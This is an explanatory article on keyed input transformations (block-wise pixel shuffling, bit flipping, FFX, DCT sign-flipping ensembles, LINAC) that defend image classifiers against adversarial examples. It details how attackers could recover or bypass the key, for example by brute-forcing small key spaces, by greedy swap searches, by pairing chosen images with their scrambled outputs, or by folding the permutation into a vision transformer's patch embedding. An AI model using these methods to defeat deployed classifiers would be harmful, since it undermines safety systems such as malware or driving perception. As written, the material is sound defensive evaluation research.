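# Secret-key input transformations as a defence against adversarial examples, and how the key is bypassed or recovered

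## What is a secret-key input transformation, and what is it meant to stop?

A secret-key input transformation is a defence that protects image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, against adversarial examples. These are pictures that an attacker has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets them wrong. The defence scrambles every picture in a way that depends on a secret number, the key, before passing it to the classifier. The designers train the classifier on pictures scrambled with the same key, so it can handle them nearly as well as an ordinary classifier handles plain ones. An attacker who lacks the key should be unable to work out which slight change would cause an error.

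### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a changed version x′ of a natural image x that the classifier labels wrongly and that satisfies D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Here D is a measure of distance and ε is a small limit called the perturbation budget. Without this limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog.

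The usual distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. Digital images store each pixel as three values between 0 and 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 means that no value moves by more than 8. A value of 128, for example, can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. That is hard to see, but the attacker may change all the values at once, and even a 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 of them. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) shows a photograph that a network labelled "tabby" with 47.96% probability. With a little noise added, the network labelled it "mosquito net" with 99.99% probability.

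Real attackers don't have to stay within such a budget, and Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited". They defend it because it is precise enough to allow measurement, and because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

### How an attacker finds the right change

With a full copy of the classifier, the attacker can use calculus. Training a neural network relies on a loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is large when the network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low score. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker computes how the loss changes with the pixels (the gradient ∇ₓL) and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

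$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Every value moves by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents a more powerful version, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a smaller step of size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

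The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. AprilPyone and Kiya ran 50 such steps of 2/255 against an undefended 18-layer network, and the attack succeeded on every image in their sample. The network had correctly labelled 95.45% of unmodified test images. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses.

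PGD needs a copy of the classifier that the attacker can run and differentiate. An attacker without one can use a query attack or a transfer attack, both described by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the real system and uses the outputs to choose the next inputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. An attacker who sees only a label can still search along the boundary between two classes, but this takes many more queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. Carlini and colleagues note that an example made for one model will often fool another with a different architecture and different training data.

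### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a defended classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. Many papers report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, which is the share of correctly labelled images that the attack turns into errors. For example, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has 72% robust accuracy.

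Ordinary training gives no robustness. The leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best-tested remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. This improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, which average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so it still fails under attack on about a quarter of test images. The best ordinary model has 99.50% clean accuracy.

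Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is, and a stronger attack can only lower the figure. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built against the particular defence.

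A key is appealing because it could provide robustness without adversarial training. AprilPyone and Kiya reported that their best keyed classifiers, trained without it, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy under PGD attacks.

### Putting a key in front of the classifier

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, distinguish two ways a classifier could be robust in practice. Its decisions could be insensitive to small changes in the input, which is the goal of adversarial training, or harmful small changes could exist but require too much computation to find. Keyed transformations are an attempt at the second.

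The defended classifier has the form

$$f(t(x, K))$$

where x is the image, K the secret key, t the keyed transformation and f an ordinary neural network. The developer picks K once, applies t with that K to every training image and trains f on the results. In use, every incoming image goes through the same t with the same K. The transformation is therefore fixed, unlike defences that draw fresh random numbers for each input. The idea descends from perceptual image encryption, which Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, trace to schemes for sharing photographs privately through online services. Those schemes hide what a picture shows. As a defence, the transformation serves to tie the network to a key.

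Pixel shuffling makes the effect on an attacker easy to see. Write the shuffling as a permutation matrix P, fixed by K, so that t(x, K) = Px, and let g(z) be the gradient of the loss at a scrambled image z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original image is

$$\nabla_x L = P^{\top} g(Px)$$

An attacker needs the key first to scramble the image before running the network on it, and again to map the resulting changes back to the right pixels. With the wrong key, the attacker runs the network on a kind of image it wasn't trained on, then changes the wrong pixels based on the result.

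The main claim for the defence is that an attacker without K can compute neither the defended classifier's output nor its gradient. Earlier preprocessing defences, such as noise filters and JPEG compression, did not offer this protection. Their output looks much like their input, so an attacker could run the real filter but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. AprilPyone and Kiya stress that a scrambled image does not resemble the original, which rules out this shortcut. Rusu and colleagues agree that denying the attacker the model's outputs looks promising, because most effective attacks need at least to approximate them. They also warn that borrowing principles from cryptography does not by itself prevent efficient attacks.

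Shuffling does not remove adversarial examples. It moves values around without altering them, so a change fits the 8/255 budget after shuffling if and only if it fits before. Anyone with the key can run PGD on the shuffled image and then unshuffle the result. The network has had only ordinary training, and there is no reason to expect it to resist this attack better than other ordinarily trained networks. The protection therefore depends entirely on the attacker being unable to apply t or find a substitute for it.

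### Kerckhoffs's principle comes to classifiers

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published the rule that everything except the key should be assumed public. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that a designer cannot reasonably assume the workings of a defence will stay secret, even from an attacker who sees only the model's answers.

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) built what was, as far as they knew, the first defence based on this rule. Their classifier picks the label with the highest score in E(P(x, k)), where E is the network and P is a public transformation with secret key k. In their experiments, P was a random reordering of all the pixels in the image. They tested the defence against two general-purpose gradient attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits)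 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

| | Undefended error, clean | Undefended error, attacked | Keyed error, clean | Keyed error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 92–100% | 1.4–3% | 9–18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.5–8.6% | 61–100% | 11.2–11.5% | 12–27.5% |

These effects are large, but they were measured on only 1,000 simple grey images per set and only against attacks that use gradients. The approach also scaled badly: when AprilPyone and Kiya shuffled whole images, clean accuracy fell to 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and to 9.99% on ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs. Their own method shuffles values only within small blocks, which preserves the picture's layout.

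Taran and colleagues "do not address" the white-box case, in which the attacker knows everything, including the key. They assume a grey-box attacker, who knows the architecture, has the training and test data and can see the classifier's answer to any input, but cannot look inside the system while it runs. They concede that an attacker who could see the output of P would easily find the key or train a replacement for P. If P only shuffles pixels, such an attacker needs just two chosen images. With 256 grey levels there are 65,536 possible pairs, so the two images can give each of the 784 pixel positions in an MNIST picture its own pair, and the pairs in the output show where every pixel went.

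They justified the assumption by saying that recognition would happen on protected servers or special devices or chips. That is reasonable for a server, but for a device in a customer's hands it assumes that the device is protected, which still has to be shown.

Later designers made different assumptions about the attacker. AprilPyone and Kiya assume the attacker can steal the network's weights but has no access to the model's output under the correct key. Rusu and colleagues assume the attacker has the weights, the training data and every detail of the algorithm, and lacks only the key, a 64-bit number. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector of adversarial inputs whose attacker knows the whole design except for one fixed secret string of bits, and must optimise against a guessed distribution of possible strings. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*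 (2018) argues that any compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query. AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model does not meet that minimum, because it denies the attacker the model's output under the correct key.

### When may a defence keep a secret?

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret on two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace, with an efficient procedure for generating a new one if the old one leaks. It must also be impossible to extract, so that an adversary who can query the system learns nothing about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions, but an attacker can recover a fixed random vector added to the network's output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

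Keyed transformations only partly meet the replacement condition. Generating a new K is quick, but the network's weights were trained with the old one, and AprilPyone and Kiya say that changing the key means retraining the model. This is inconvenient for one model on one server. A manufacturer that gives each product its own key, as Taran and colleagues recommend, would have to retrain a model and install new weights for every leaked key.

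AprilPyone and Kiya state that an attacker cannot recover the key K from the training data or the model. This is clearly true of the training data, since K is chosen independently of it. It is less obvious for the model, because its weights are trained on images scrambled with K and therefore depend on K. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can exploit that dependence.

Secrets are easier to protect in Gmail than on a device the attacker holds, because Gmail's classifier runs on Google's own servers. An attacker can send it files but can't take apart the machine. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, the model that helps Gmail decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment, and evaded it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. They then developed a defence that assumes the defender may keep a small set of secrets. Against the defended model, a well-resourced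 attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put the defence into production.

### Four attackers

Both Taran and colleagues and AprilPyone and Kiya propose using keyed classifiers in self-driving cars. A car's computer has to hold the weights, the scrambling code and the key, and the car's owner has unsupervised physical access to it. How much protection remains depends on what the attacker can do with that computer, and there are four main cases.

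- **The attacker has the weights but not the key.** This is the case that AprilPyone and Kiya and Rusu and colleagues had in mind, and it arises when somebody copies or leaks the model file. The defence then depends on the weights being useless to anyone who cannot scramble images correctly.

- **The attacker can run the device.** Anyone who can show pictures to the classifier and read its answers is in this position. The device applies the correct key on the attacker's behalf, so a query attack can go ahead without recovering K.

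- **The attacker can read the device's memory.** The key may be sitting there, or else a scrambled image next to its original, which for simple shuffling is nearly as good. With either in hand the attacker is back in the white-box case that Taran and colleagues set aside, unless the hardware or the code can hide what the processor is doing.

- **The attacker holds one device and targets another.** Owners who fool their own cars mostly endanger themselves, and the greater worry is what a dismantled car reveals about everyone else's. If every car has its own key, the attack becomes a transfer attack with an unusually good surrogate, a model that may share the target's task, architecture and training data and differ only in the key.

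## How do keyed pixel shuffling, bit flipping and block encryption work?

AprilPyone and Kiya's three transformations differ only in the step that changes the pixel values inside a small square of the image. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) used only pixel shuffling. Their longer paper, also published in a journal in 2021, added bit flipping and a form of encryption called FFX.

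### From picture to blocks and back

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the picture into squares of M by M pixels, padding the edges if the sides don't divide evenly. Each square, or block, holds M × M × 3 values, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue one.
2. Write out the values of each block in a row, always in the same order. This gives a vector b of length n = 3M².
3. Transform each vector with the key K.
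4. Fold each vector back into a square and return the square to its old place.

With a block size of M = 4, a CIFAR-10 image splits into an 8 by 8 grid of blocks with 48 values each. The transformed image has the same dimensions as the original, so an existing classifier can process it without redesign.

Only step 3 uses the key. AprilPyone and Kiya use K to seed a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. The generator produces one vector of length n, which determines all the scrambling. A device that classifies pictures therefore needs only the vector, not the seed. For shuffling with M = 4, the vector is a list of 48 numbers below 48, which fit into 36 bytes.

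### Pixel shuffling

For shuffling, the generator puts the positions 0 to n − 1 in a random order, v. The new value at position k is the old value at position v_k:

$$b'(k) = b(v_k)$$

A grey block of 2 by 2 pixels, with one value per pixel, is small enough to do by hand. Let the top row be 52 and 60 and the bottom row 200 and 210, so that the block is dark above and bright below. Written in a row, it is b = (52, 60, 200, 210). Suppose the key gives v = (3, 0, 2, 1). Position 0 then takes the value from position 3, which is 210. Position 1 takes 52 from position 0, position 2 keeps its 200, and position 3 takes 60 from position 1. Folded back into a square, the result is

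$$\begin{pmatrix} 52 & 60 \\ 200 & 210 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 210 & 52 \\ 200 & 60 \end{pmatrix}$$

The horizontal edge has become a vertical one.

In a colour picture the same block has 12 values, and shuffling moves each one separately. A pixel's red value can become its neighbour's blue value, so the scrambled block can contain colours that the original didn't.

AprilPyone and Kiya give two conflicting versions of the rule. Their pseudo-code fetches the value from position v_k, as above, while their formula sends the value at position k to position v_k. These are inverse operations, and the formula would turn the toy block into (60, 210, 200, 52). The choice makes no difference to the defence as long as training and use follow the same rule, because the inverse of a random permutation is just as random. An attacker who has stolen v may need to try both.

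### Bit flipping

For bit flipping, the generator produces a vector r with equal numbers of zeros and ones. A value p becomes 255 − p where r_k is 1 and stays the same where r_k is 0. The method is called bit flipping because this subtraction inverts all eight bits of p, so 60 (00111100) becomes 195 (11000011).

With r = (0, 1, 1, 0), the toy block (52, 60, 200, 210) becomes (52, 195, 55, 210), like a photographic negative at half the positions. In colour, a pixel may have its red value inverted and its green value unchanged. Applying the same r again restores the picture.

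Flipping also preserves the distance between two values, since 255 − a and 255 − b are as far apart as a and b. As with shuffling, a perturbation that fits the 8/255 budget before the transformation fits it afterwards. Unlike shuffling, however, flipping leaves values in their original positions, which probably explains why large blocks reduced clean accuracy much less with bit flipping than with shuffling in the designers' tests.

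### FFX encryption

Bit flipping offers only two options per position. FFX replaces the flip with format-preserving encryption, whose output has the same format as its input, so a three-digit number becomes another three-digit number. It belongs to the Feistel family of ciphers, which split the input into two parts and repeatedly mix a scrambled version of one part into the other in a way that the holder of the password can reverse. AprilPyone and Kiya chose three digits because the largest colour value, 255, needs three. Each of the 256 possible values becomes a number from 0 to 999.

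The key K again picks half the positions, and a separate password determines the cipher. At the chosen positions, the cipher replaces p with Enc(p), and the other values stay the same. The procedure then divides every value by the largest in the picture to scale them to between 0 and 1. Suppose the cipher turns 60 into 731 and 200 into 84 in the toy block, and the largest value in the picture is 998. The block becomes (52, 731, 84, 210), and after the division (0.052, 0.732, 0.084, 0.210).

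This is a weak form of encryption, even though it uses a cipher. There are only 256 possible inputs, so the program encrypts each one once and stores the results in a lookup table. The designers present this as an advantage because the transformation then needs almost no computation. The cipher therefore replaces a given value with the same result at every chosen position of every block. An attacker who sees enough original values next to their replacements can copy the table without knowing the password.

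Unlike the other two methods, FFX maps neighbouring pixel values to unrelated ones, which matters even if the key leaks. For example, 60 might become 731 while 61 becomes 12. A tiny change to the picture can therefore be a huge change to the network's input, and vice versa. As a result, the simple attack on shuffling, which runs PGD on the scrambled picture and then unscrambles the result, no longer stays within the budget. This probably would not stop a determined attacker who has the key and the table. Half the positions are not encrypted, and the gradient passes through them as usual apart from the division. At each encrypted position, a budget of 8/255 leaves at most 17 possible values, and the attacker can look up the table's output for each one.

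### One code for every block

AprilPyone and Kiya use one key for all the blocks of all training and test pictures. This is what allows a network to learn from the scrambled pictures. With the toy permutation, every block that is dark above and bright below turns into one that is bright on the left and dark on the right, wherever it lies and whatever the picture shows. A block with a vertical edge, (10, 240, 12, 238), turns into (238, 10, 12, 240), which is a small chequerboard:

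$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 240 \\ 12 & 238 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 238 & 10 \\ 12 & 240 \end{pmatrix}$$

During training, the network can learn that the chequerboard indicates an edge, so it doesn't need the edge itself as input. The same association applies in every other block.

Shuffling the whole picture, as Taran and colleagues did, is also a fixed permutation and loses no information. Maung Maung (2022), in *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access*, a thesis by the first of the two designers, treats it as the special case in which the block is as large as the picture. He attributes the loss of accuracy to the disrupted correlation between neighbouring pixels, which tend to have similar values in a photograph. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, slides small filters over neighbouring pixels to find local patterns. After all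 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture are shuffled, a pixel's neighbours come from unrelated parts of the scene. Identical edges in the top left and bottom right corners also become two unrelated sets of scattered values, so the network can't apply what it learned from one to the other.

Block-wise shuffling moves pixels only within small blocks. The blocks stay in order, so sky remains above road and only the detail inside each block is scrambled. Larger blocks scramble more of the detail. In the first paper, clean accuracy fell from 94.08% at M = 2 to 91.55% at M = 4 and 73.51% at M = 16. The filters probably add to the loss. A filter that moves one pixel at a time lines up with the grid of blocks at many different offsets, 16 for M = 4 and 256 for M = 16, and the same scrambled pattern looks different at each.

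Reusing one key for every block and image makes it easier to recover. The overview by Kiya and colleagues mentions a privacy scheme that can give each block its own key. For protecting photographs, the overview recommends a new key for each image, as a safeguard against attackers who obtain originals together with their scrambled versions. A classifier trained with a single key can't switch keys for each image, and an attacker who has one CIFAR-10 image and its scrambled version has 64 blocks scrambled with the same permutation.

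An attacker who can choose the input needs two images to undo the whole-image shuffling of Taran and colleagues, but here one block of 48 different values is enough. Maung Maung therefore assumes that the scrambled images stay secret along with the key, and advises treating the transformation as an internal layer whose output the system never saves.

### How many keys are there?

An attacker who has no scrambled pictures might try guessing. The number of possible permutations of n values is n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. For bit flipping and FFX, the key decides which half of the positions to change, so the number is "n choose n/2":

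$$N_{\text{shuffle}} = n!, \qquad N_{\text{flip}} = N_{\text{FFX}} = \frac{n!}{(n/2)!\,(n/2)!}$$

The table gives these numbers for the four block sizes that the designers tried, with the nearest power of two in brackets.

| Block size M | Values per block n | Shuffling | Bit flipping or FFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4.8 × 10⁸ (2²⁹) | 924 (2¹⁰) |
| 4 | 48 | 1.2 × 10⁶¹ (2²⁰³) | 3.2 × 10¹³ (2⁴⁵) |
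| 8 | 192 | 3.6 × 10³⁵⁶ (2¹¹⁸⁴) | 3.6 × 10⁵⁶ (2¹⁸⁸) |
| 16 | 768 | 2⁶²⁵⁹ | 2⁷⁶³ |

An attacker who has the weights can test a key by checking how well the network classifies a few labelled pictures. At 1,000 keys a second, trying every key at M = 2 would take under a second for bit flipping and less than six days for shuffling. At M = 4, which the designers preferred, trying every flipping pattern would take about 1,000 years on one machine at that speed, or one year on a thousand of them. That search is large but conceivable, and the number of patterns is far below the 2¹²⁸ keys that cryptographers usually expect of a modern cipher. The 2²⁰³ permutations at M = 4 are too many to search. Maung Maung concedes that brute force works for small blocks and refers to a later scheme that shuffles and flips together without lowering accuracy. That scheme also drops the rule that exactly half the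 positions must flip, which gives 48! × 2⁴⁸ keys at M = 4, or about 2²⁵¹.

The table counts every possible permutation, but the generator can't produce more permutations than there are seeds. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion keys, whether the block has 48 values or 768. An attacker who knows the generator, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, could test them all in 50 days at the same speed. With a 64-bit seed, the search would take hundreds of millions of years for shuffling. Flipping at M = 4 has only 2⁴⁵ patterns, so its search would stay at that size. The seed must have at least 203 bits to make all 48! permutations reachable.

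For FFX, the key count omits the password. AprilPyone and Kiya argue that the password does not matter because the output always has three digits and the attacker can assume any password. That seems wrong for counting keys, because two passwords generally produce different tables, and a network trained with one password has not been trained on pictures scrambled with the other. If the designer keeps the password secret, it should count as part of the key.

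The size of a key space measures an attacker's work only if wrong guesses reveal nothing. A good cipher meets this condition, because a key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. With pixel shuffling, a guess that has 46 of 48 positions right gives the network almost the picture it expects. The network will probably still classify many pictures correctly, so the attacker can infer that the guess is close. AprilPyone and Kiya designed a search that uses this information, starting from a random vector and swapping two entries whenever the swap raises accuracy on a batch of pictures. There are 1,128 pairs among 48 positions, so ten rounds take 11,280 trials, a tiny fraction of the 3.2 × 10¹³ possible bit-flipping keys. In their tests, the search defeated bit flipping but not shuffling or FFX.

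### When the network's first layer can absorb the key

The key also takes a simpler form in networks that cut up the picture themselves. A vision transformer, a common alternative to convolutional networks for classifying images, cuts each picture into square patches and writes out the values of each patch in a row. It then multiplies every row by the same learned matrix W, called the patch embedding. For patches of 4 by 4 colour pixels, W has 48 columns, one for each value in the patch.

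Suppose that the patches are the same size as the blocks of the keyed transformation and line up with them. Shuffling a block b is multiplication by a permutation matrix P, in which row k has a single 1 in column v_k and zeros elsewhere. The first layer of the defended network therefore computes W(Pb). Matrix multiplication allows the brackets to move:

$$W(Pb) = (WP)b$$

The left side is the first layer applied to a shuffled block, and the right side is a different first layer, WP, applied to the original block. Multiplying W by P on the right only reorders the columns of W, so column v_k of WP is column k of W.

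We can check this on the toy block, using a W with the single row (1, −1, 0, 2). Applying W to the shuffled block (210, 52, 200, 60) gives 210 − 52 + 0 + 120 = 278. Reordering the columns of W gives WP = (−1, 2, 0, 1), and applying WP to the original block (52, 60, 200, 210) gives −52 + 120 + 0 + 210 = 278.

Later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the two networks give the same answer to every picture. A vision transformer with keyed shuffling is therefore an ordinary vision transformer whose first-layer columns are in a secret order. An attacker who finds the right order has a classifier that runs on plain pictures and has ordinary gradients, so PGD works on it without using the key.

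*Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* (Kiya, Iijima and colleagues, 2022) derives this for rows instead of columns, because it writes the matrix the other way round, and extends it to bit flipping. Networks commonly rescale values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 by replacing x with 2x − 1. A flipped value 1 − x then becomes 2(1 − x) − 1 = −(2x − 1), so flipping only changes the sign. If D is a diagonal matrix with −1 at the flipped positions and 1 elsewhere, then W(Db) = (WD)b, and the key determines which columns of W change sign.

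FFX does not fit this pattern, because matrix multiplication can't reproduce an arbitrary lookup table. An attacker would have to keep the table, or an imitation of it, in front of the first layer.

A more complicated key does not help as long as the transformation stays linear. *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (2023) replaces the permutation with a random invertible matrix of real numbers. There are vastly more such matrices than permutations, but W(Ab) = (WA)b still holds for any matrix A. An attacker needs only the product WA, not A itself, to make adversarial examples. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (2022) uses the same identity for ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also begins with a patch embedding.

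These papers use the identity to benefit the model's owner. Kiya and colleagues train a vision transformer on plain pictures, then reorder its patch embedding to match a key. The resulting model classifies scrambled pictures exactly as well as the original classifies plain ones. Changing the key takes only another reordering, whereas AprilPyone and Kiya's convolutional classifiers must be retrained. The method of Kiya and colleagues can also scramble the order of the blocks, because a vision transformer stores the position of each patch in a separate table, which the owner can reorder too.

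Reordering the columns of the patch embedding is convenient, but it can expose the key when the original model is public. The columns themselves don't change, so anyone who has both versions can match the 48 columns of one to those of the other and read off the permutation. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) instead fine-tunes the patch embedding on shuffled images, which changes the columns as well as their order.

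Training on shuffled pictures from the start should lead to the same kind of network. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer* (2022) points out that the patch embedding can adapt to shuffling, since both are linear and shuffling is reversible. The argument goes further if the entries of W start as independent random numbers, because then no column differs in kind from any other before training. Training on shuffled pictures is then the same process as training on plain ones with the columns relabelled. It produces an ordinary vision transformer with relabelled columns, so shuffling need not reduce accuracy.

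AprilPyone and Kiya's classifiers were convolutional networks, whose small overlapping filters straddle the edges of the blocks. No single reordering of a filter's weights works at every offset, so the first layer can't incorporate P exactly. The transformation is still linear, and is equivalent to an extra layer in front of the network that multiplies every block by the same 48 by 48 matrix. Of the matrix's 2,304 entries, 48 are ones and the rest are zeros. An attacker who has stolen the weights already has every other layer of the classifier.

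## How do keyed feature diversification and keyed image encodings work?

Shuffling, bit flipping and FFX act on one small block at a time, and an attacker can write each of them down as a small matrix or a short table. Other designers have looked for secrets that are harder to write down. The group that introduced keyed classifiers began by using many keys at once.

### Many keys, many classifiers

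Shuffling a whole image with a single key greatly reduces accuracy on natural photographs. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019), a classifier's test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 21% with plain images to 47.03% when it was trained and tested on shuffled ones.

Their first remedy was to train several classifiers, each on images shuffled with its own key, and add up the probabilities they give each class. The system picks the class with the largest total. Suppose three classifiers give "cat" 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, and "dog" 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. Cat wins by 1.6 to 1.2, although two of the three prefer dog. Five classifiers reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 41.47% and 25 reduced it to 39%, still nearly twice the error of an undefended classifier. Adding the probabilities makes the predictions of poor classifiers more stable, but it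 can't restore the local detail that shuffling destroys.

The group therefore moved the key from the pixels to the frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses, rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns and gives each pattern a number, its coefficient. Low-frequency patterns carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency patterns carry edges and texture. Each classifier receives

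$$f(x) = W^{-1} P\, W x$$

where W computes the coefficients, P reverses the sign of those that the key selects, and W⁻¹ turns the result back into a picture.

A block of four grey pixels has only four patterns: the average, the left-right contrast, the top-bottom contrast and the diagonal contrast. For the block with 52 and 60 above 200 and 210, the average is 130.5 and the contrasts are −4.5, −74.5 and 0.5. The top left pixel is the sum of all four numbers, 52, and the other pixels use the same numbers with some of the signs reversed. If the key reverses the top-bottom contrast, the block becomes

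$$\begin{pmatrix} 52 & 60 \\ 200 & 210 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 201 & 209 \\ 51 & 61 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average is the same as before, but the dark half is now at the bottom.

Reversing signs across all the frequencies did no better than shuffling pixels. Accuracy recovered only when Taran and colleagues left the low frequencies unchanged. They divided the coefficients into four equal quarters, and each classifier reversed signs in only one of the three higher-frequency quarters, which hold vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail. Each of these three quarters had one to five keys, so the system had three to 15 classifiers. In a CIFAR-10 picture, a quarter holds 256 coefficients per colour, so a key that sets every sign independently has at least 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

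The defender can train the classifiers one at a time, because the plain sum that combines them has no trainable parameters. The attacker must work on all the channels together, which is harder, as the designers argue. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so an attacker who has the keys needs about 15 times as much computation for 15 classifiers as for one.

### How much of the protection comes from the key?

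Taran and colleagues tested the system with three versions of an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. One version measures the change by its overall length (ℓ2), one by the number of altered pixels (ℓ0) and one by the largest single alteration (ℓ∞). The table gives error rates on the first 1,000 test images of each set, and the attacked columns show the range over the three versions.

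| | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | 3 classifiers, clean | 3 classifiers, attacked | 15 classifiers, clean | 15 classifiers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 99.99–100% | 0.5% | 2.81–19.3% | 0.5% | 2.06–17.42% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.5% | 99.9–100% | 8.1% | 9.2–10.62% | 7.4% | 8.49–9.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21% | 100% | 21.2% | 22.42–25.72% | 19.2% | 20.92–23.28% |

The defence barely reduces clean accuracy, and using 15 classifiers improves it. It is weakest against the ℓ0 attack on MNIST, which adds marks as bright as the digit.

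Taran and colleagues don't say which model they computed the attacks on. The undefended classifier got practically every attacked image wrong, so they probably computed the attacks on that classifier or an identical one, then showed the same images to the keyed system. If so, the table measures how well an attack on one network transfers to others. Carlini and Wagner's attack is a poor test of transfer because it makes a change only just large enough to fool the network it was computed on. That change may well fail to fool a slightly different network, whether or not the network uses a key.

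One of the group's own experiments supports this reading. They set the coefficients in the same three fixed quarters to zero instead of reversing their signs. This blurs the picture slightly and involves no randomness, so there was no key. With three classifiers, the error on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 23.27% to 27.08%, only about one point worse than with keyed signs. An attacker who knows about the blur can build it into a copy of the system and compute gradients through it, so most of the robustness in the table probably has little to do with secrecy.

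Every classifier receives the low-frequency quarter unaltered, whatever the choice of signs, so a perturbation made only of low frequencies reaches all 15 classifiers unchanged. The designers suggest that the key could also set the positions and sizes of the quarters, but they kept both fixed in their experiments.

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustification of Deep Net Classifiers by Key Based Diversified Aggregation with Pre-Filtering*, named the design key-based diversified aggregation and put a filter in front of it. The filter compares each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 window around it and, if the difference exceeds a threshold, replaces the pixel with the window's average. This targets attacks that change a few pixels a lot. With three classifiers, it lowered the CIFAR-10 error under the ℓ0 attack from 25.72% to 24.58%, but the errors under the other two versions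 of the attack did not change. The filter has no key, so an attacker can copy it.

The same paper also tests the defence against the OnePixel attack, which alters one, three or five pixels and needs only a classifier's outputs. The attack raised the error of an undefended 18-layer network from 9.5% to between 36.96% and 59.74%, while nine keyed classifiers stayed at 7.7% to 7.8%, about the same as their clean error of 7.8%. With a second type of network, the keyed system's error was lower on images with three altered pixels (8.3%) than on clean ones (8.9%). An attack that used the keyed system's own outputs should not lower its error, since it could leave unchanged any image the system already misclassified. These attacks, too, were therefore probably generated on the undefended network.

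Taran and colleagues still assume that no attacker can see the intermediate results, since one who did could replace the keyed steps with "bypass mappers". A journal version, *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses*, appeared in 2020.

### LINAC stores each picture in a small network

Each sign-reversing channel is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplying the picture by a fixed matrix. Rusu and colleagues chose a nonlinear transformation instead. Their defence, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), trains a new small neural network for every picture it classifies.

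The small network Φ is an implicit neural representation, meaning a network that stores a picture as a function. Its input is the position p of a pixel and its output is a colour. Training it on a picture x means lowering the total error over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, x) = \sum_{i,j} \left\| \Phi_\phi(p_{i,j}) - x(p_{i,j}) \right\|^2$$

where φ stands for the small network's weights. LINAC does not use the colours that come out. It uses what happens halfway through the network:

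1. Seed a random number generator with the key, a 64-bit integer, and draw the starting weights of a network with five hidden layers of 256 units.
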